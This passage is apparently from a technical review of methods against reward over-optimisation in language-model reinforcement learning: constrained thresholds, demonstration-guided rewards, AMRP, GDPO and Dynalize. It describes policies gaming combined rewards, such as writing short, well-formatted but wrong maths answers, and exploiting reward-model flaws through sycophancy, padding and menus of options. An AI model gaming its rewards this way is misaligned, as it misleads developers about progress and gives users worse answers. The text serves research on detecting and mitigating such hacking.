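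The remaining weight goes to keeping the policy close to the starting model. With two rewards, this weight is 2 minus the sum of their multipliers. For example, if the METEOR reward is too low and its multiplier is 0.8, while the intent reward is too high and its multiplier is −0.3, the weight is 1.5.

Across five random seeds, ξ-PPO reached a higher evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had used ten preliminary runs to choose those weights. A version that required each score to reach its threshold did almost as well, but its intent score kept rising past the proxy point. In runs three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO, whose best weights depended on run length.

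Lowering both thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but reduced the final score. Raising both by 10% made the policy keep optimising the rewards beyond the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the fitted surface worked better than the two separate proxy points.

The method needs some measure of true quality to find the point where quality starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation required with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, though it still needs repeated evaluations. They caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small in their task, which made a good starting guess likely. With a trustworthy evaluation, the method can limit the damage from a flawed reward, but it does not fix the reward. OpenAI could have used it to cap the thumbs reward only if it had already been measuring sycophancy or something close to it.

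A threshold also applies to an average. An intent score of 0.48 means 48% of the lines have the right purpose, but the constraint does not determine which ones. With a preference reward model, a policy could meet its threshold with a mix of very high and very low scores, and some of the high scores could come from exploits.

The multipliers can be hard to control too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the approach to a learned reward model and used a gold model to find the proxy point. The multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its threshold, so the researchers changed how they bounded it. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the theory guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the policies over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM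 Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap with a different update rule.

Human-written answers can provide the thresholds instead of a gold reward. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy for scoring the same as a person's answer to the same prompt:

new reward = −(score of the policy's answer − score of the human answer)²

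Rita and colleagues penalise an answer by the squared difference between its score and a human answer's score. If the human answer scores 2, an answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of −0.25 and one that scores 4 receives −4. With several rewards, the method calculates this penalty for each, puts the results on a common scale and adds them. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, they combined a preference reward with a reward for brevity, and used the human-preferred summaries to set the target for both. Across their tasks, the method did about as well as carefully tuned alternatives.

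This approach needs a good human example answer for every training prompt. It removes the incentive to score far above the human answer, but the scores of good and bad answers still overlap, so a bad answer that scores the same as the human one still earns the maximum reward.

### When a weighted sum favours guessing

A combined reward can fail even when each part measures what it should. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1. They rewarded a correct final answer, the required format, and a length of at most 2,800 tokens, with partial credit for longer responses up to 3,000 tokens.

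Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total rose because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted answers that were usually wrong, but a developer who watched only the total would have thought it was improving.

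Yuan and colleagues attribute this to lost information. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long has the same total as a wrong one that is well formatted and too long, so the total doesn't show which quality earned the point. The weights alone could also produce the failure. Suppose that, on a hard problem, a careful solution runs out of tokens half the time and earns nothing, and otherwise earns all three points, for an average of 1.5. A quick guess always satisfies the format and length rules and is correct a tenth of the time, for an average of 2.1. Guessing therefore earns more on average, although a complete and correct solution still has the highest possible score. The careful solution would have the higher average only if accuracy had more than 2.5 times the weight of each of the other rewards.

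The untrained model's results suggest that this trade-off was real. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, its length score was 25.8 out of 100, so most of its answers reached the limit.

Once guessing becomes common, the policy has fewer chances to learn from correct answers. GRPO drew eight answers to each problem. If all problems were equally hard, a group would have no correct answer 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, but 47% of the time at 0.090. When a group has no correct answer, every answer gets the same accuracy reward, so only format and length affect what the policy learns.

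Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. ArmoRM's gate also varies its weights, but according to the prompt, whereas AMRP responds to the policy's recent results. It gives each reward a priority that is the product of three quantities:

shortfall = ln(1 + e^(5(m − m_i)))

volatility = 1 + s_i/m_i

lack of progress = ln(1 + e^(−5Δ_i))

Here m_i is the running average of reward i, m is the mean of the m_i, s_i is the running standard deviation of reward i, and Δ_i is the latest change in m_i. The constants are those for the mathematics experiment. AMRP then sets the weights in proportion to the priorities, scaled so that the weights average 1.

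Suppose the pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, format and length hold steady at averages of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87, and the other two get about 0.07 each. A correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.87, compared with 0.13 for a wrong answer that passes on both.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

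| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics, while training with AMRP made it better. However, AMRP scored about 25 points lower than fixed weights on both format and length. Yuan and colleagues say that AMRP gives the best trade-off in every setting, but equal fixed weights gave a higher simple average of the accuracy, format and length scores (75.4 against 66.7). AMRP is better here only because accuracy matters more than format and length, and its formula does not include that judgement.

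The main results come from single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems. AIME accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 32.0% depending on the strength of the volatility term. Whenever the researchers varied one setting, the default gave the highest average accuracy, so they may have chosen the defaults on the same benchmarks. Still, every version they tried scored far higher than equal fixed weights, so the main result does not depend on finding the best settings.

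AMRP also helped when the rewards were for correctness and accurate citations. With fixed weights, a policy could cite a relevant document without answering the question. In one example, the cited source contained the answer, a person's name, but the policy described a government department instead. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMRP raised the average of correctness and citation quality across two datasets from 59.2 to 75.6.

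Yuan and colleagues' experiment with a preference reward model, ArmoRM, is less informative because they used its scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence both to train the policies and to evaluate them. AMRP raised the average score by about half a point for both policies, but a policy that exploited ArmoRM's errors would also have scored well, so this test cannot detect over-optimisation.

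AMRP needs no gold reward. It also needs no advance estimate of which reward will be easiest, which is useful because this varies between tasks. In a tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (2026), for example, correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. But AMRP needs rewards on comparable scales, and it assumes that a low score is worth raising. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not check the rewards themselves. If frank answers earned few thumbs-up ratings, it could increase the weight of the thumbs reward and make the policy more sycophantic.

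### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO can lose information even after the developer has chosen sensible reward weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which gives training signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the signals are the same.

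Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) changes the order of these steps. It first normalises each reward separately by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps the signal from growing as the developer adds rewards. In the example, before the final rescaling, passing both tests now gives signals of −1.41 and 1.41, while passing one still gives −0.71 and 0.71.

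GDPO's separate normalisation does not recover all the lost information. Suppose two answers are correct but badly formatted and a third is wrong but well formatted. Each answer has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all three a signal of zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero signals in a case like this, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so the policy still cannot learn to prefer the correct answers.

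Normalising can even make the less important reward outweigh the more important one. Suppose eight answers in a group of 16 are correct, and one of those eight is the only answer with bad formatting. Because format failures are rare in the group, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. The correct but badly formatted answer gets a signal of about −2.8, while a wrong but well-formatted answer gets about −0.7. Under a plain sum, the two would have tied.

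GDPO usually did better than GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to use software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation had helped with a single preference reward in earlier research, but here it lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format.

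With GDPO, the policy still learned the easiest reward first. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell at first. In a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The policy kept to the length limit clearly less closely only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

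A change to the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave credit for a short answer only if it was also correct. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
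| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of GDPO and the conditional reward beat the untrained model's accuracy, and it did so by 2.3 points, which is less than one AIME problem. It is more certain that the model kept its accuracy while writing far fewer long answers. In the earlier example of guessing on a hard problem, giving format and length credit only for correct answers would leave the careful solution's average reward at 1.5 and lower the guess's from 2.1 to 0.3.

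Later results support conditional rewards more consistently than they support GDPO. When Yuan and colleagues used GDPO with equal weights, accuracy averaged 52.5%, well above GRPO's 37.5% but below the untrained model's 55.9%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning, describes four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it, none of which beat a simpler system that made other rewards depend on correctness. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the normalisation did not cause every failure.

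GDPO has also worked with a preference reward model. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a Bradley–Terry preference reward and a checklist reward for whether the image matched the request. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score, while training on both with GDPO improved both scores.

GDPO needs separate rewards but no information about true quality. The conditional version also requires the developer to decide which reward comes first and what score is good enough. These decisions are easy for a mathematics answer but hard for a comforting reply. Neither version can correct a wrong reward. GDPO would put OpenAI's thumbs reward on the same scale as its primary reward and could magnify trivial differences between the thumbs scores in a group.

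### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues try to correct the reward itself by looking for exploits as the policy develops them. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the preference reward model and subtracts half a point for each listed fault in an answer:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for faults in answers that the reward model scores higher than others in the same group, since training already discourages the rest. It can propose a new penalty only if it finds the same fault in answers to at least two prompts. A check for duplicates prevents two penalties from punishing the same fault. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against the current list of penalties, and the system drops penalties that no longer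 apply to any sampled answer.

In the counselling experiment, the method found 20 faults, including asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and giving an unrequested explanation of the science behind a simple exercise. By the end of ordinary training, more than 90% of the policy's replies had at least one of these faults, and the average was over four per reply. With the penalties, the average was below two. Opening with "Okay" became more common under both methods until a penalty covered it.

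With the penalty, the policy's score on MindEval, the counselling benchmark, peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The peak was 0.23 points higher than with the reward model alone, and the final score was 0.43 points higher. On the creative writing benchmark, the score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, gains of 3.2 and 5.7 points. The reward model gave the penalised policies lower scores in both tasks, which would be expected if the policies trained without the penalty had earned some of their reward through exploits.

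GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also judged the MindEval conversations, so its scores could have favoured policies that avoided traits it tends to mark down. Two other language models judged the same conversations and found similar or larger gains. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter replies, because most of the counselling penalties mention padding or added length, and the MindEval judge had instructions about length.

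Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 new preference pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed faults and the other had at least one. Test accuracy hardly changed after retraining, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the retrained model again improved and then got worse on MindEval, mostly because of different faults. Letting the reward model see several turns of a conversation didn't prevent the decline either.

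Dynalize needs a reviewing language model that can identify bad answers, but it does not need a list of exploits or a gold score in advance. It can counteract a wrong reward only after the policy has started to exploit it, and only if the reviewing model detects the error. A half-point penalty also leaves some incentive if the reward model's bonus for the fault exceeds half a point. If both models treated the same medical myth as true, the reviewing model would be unlikely to propose a penalty. It could also propose a penalty for a useful habit, and the policy would then learn to avoid that habit.

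The experiments covered one task at a time. Baldo and colleagues expect exploits to be harder to detect when a policy trains on several tasks together, as is usual for a general assistant. A sample of 32 answers would then contain only a few from each task, so a habit confined to one task might not appear under two prompts.
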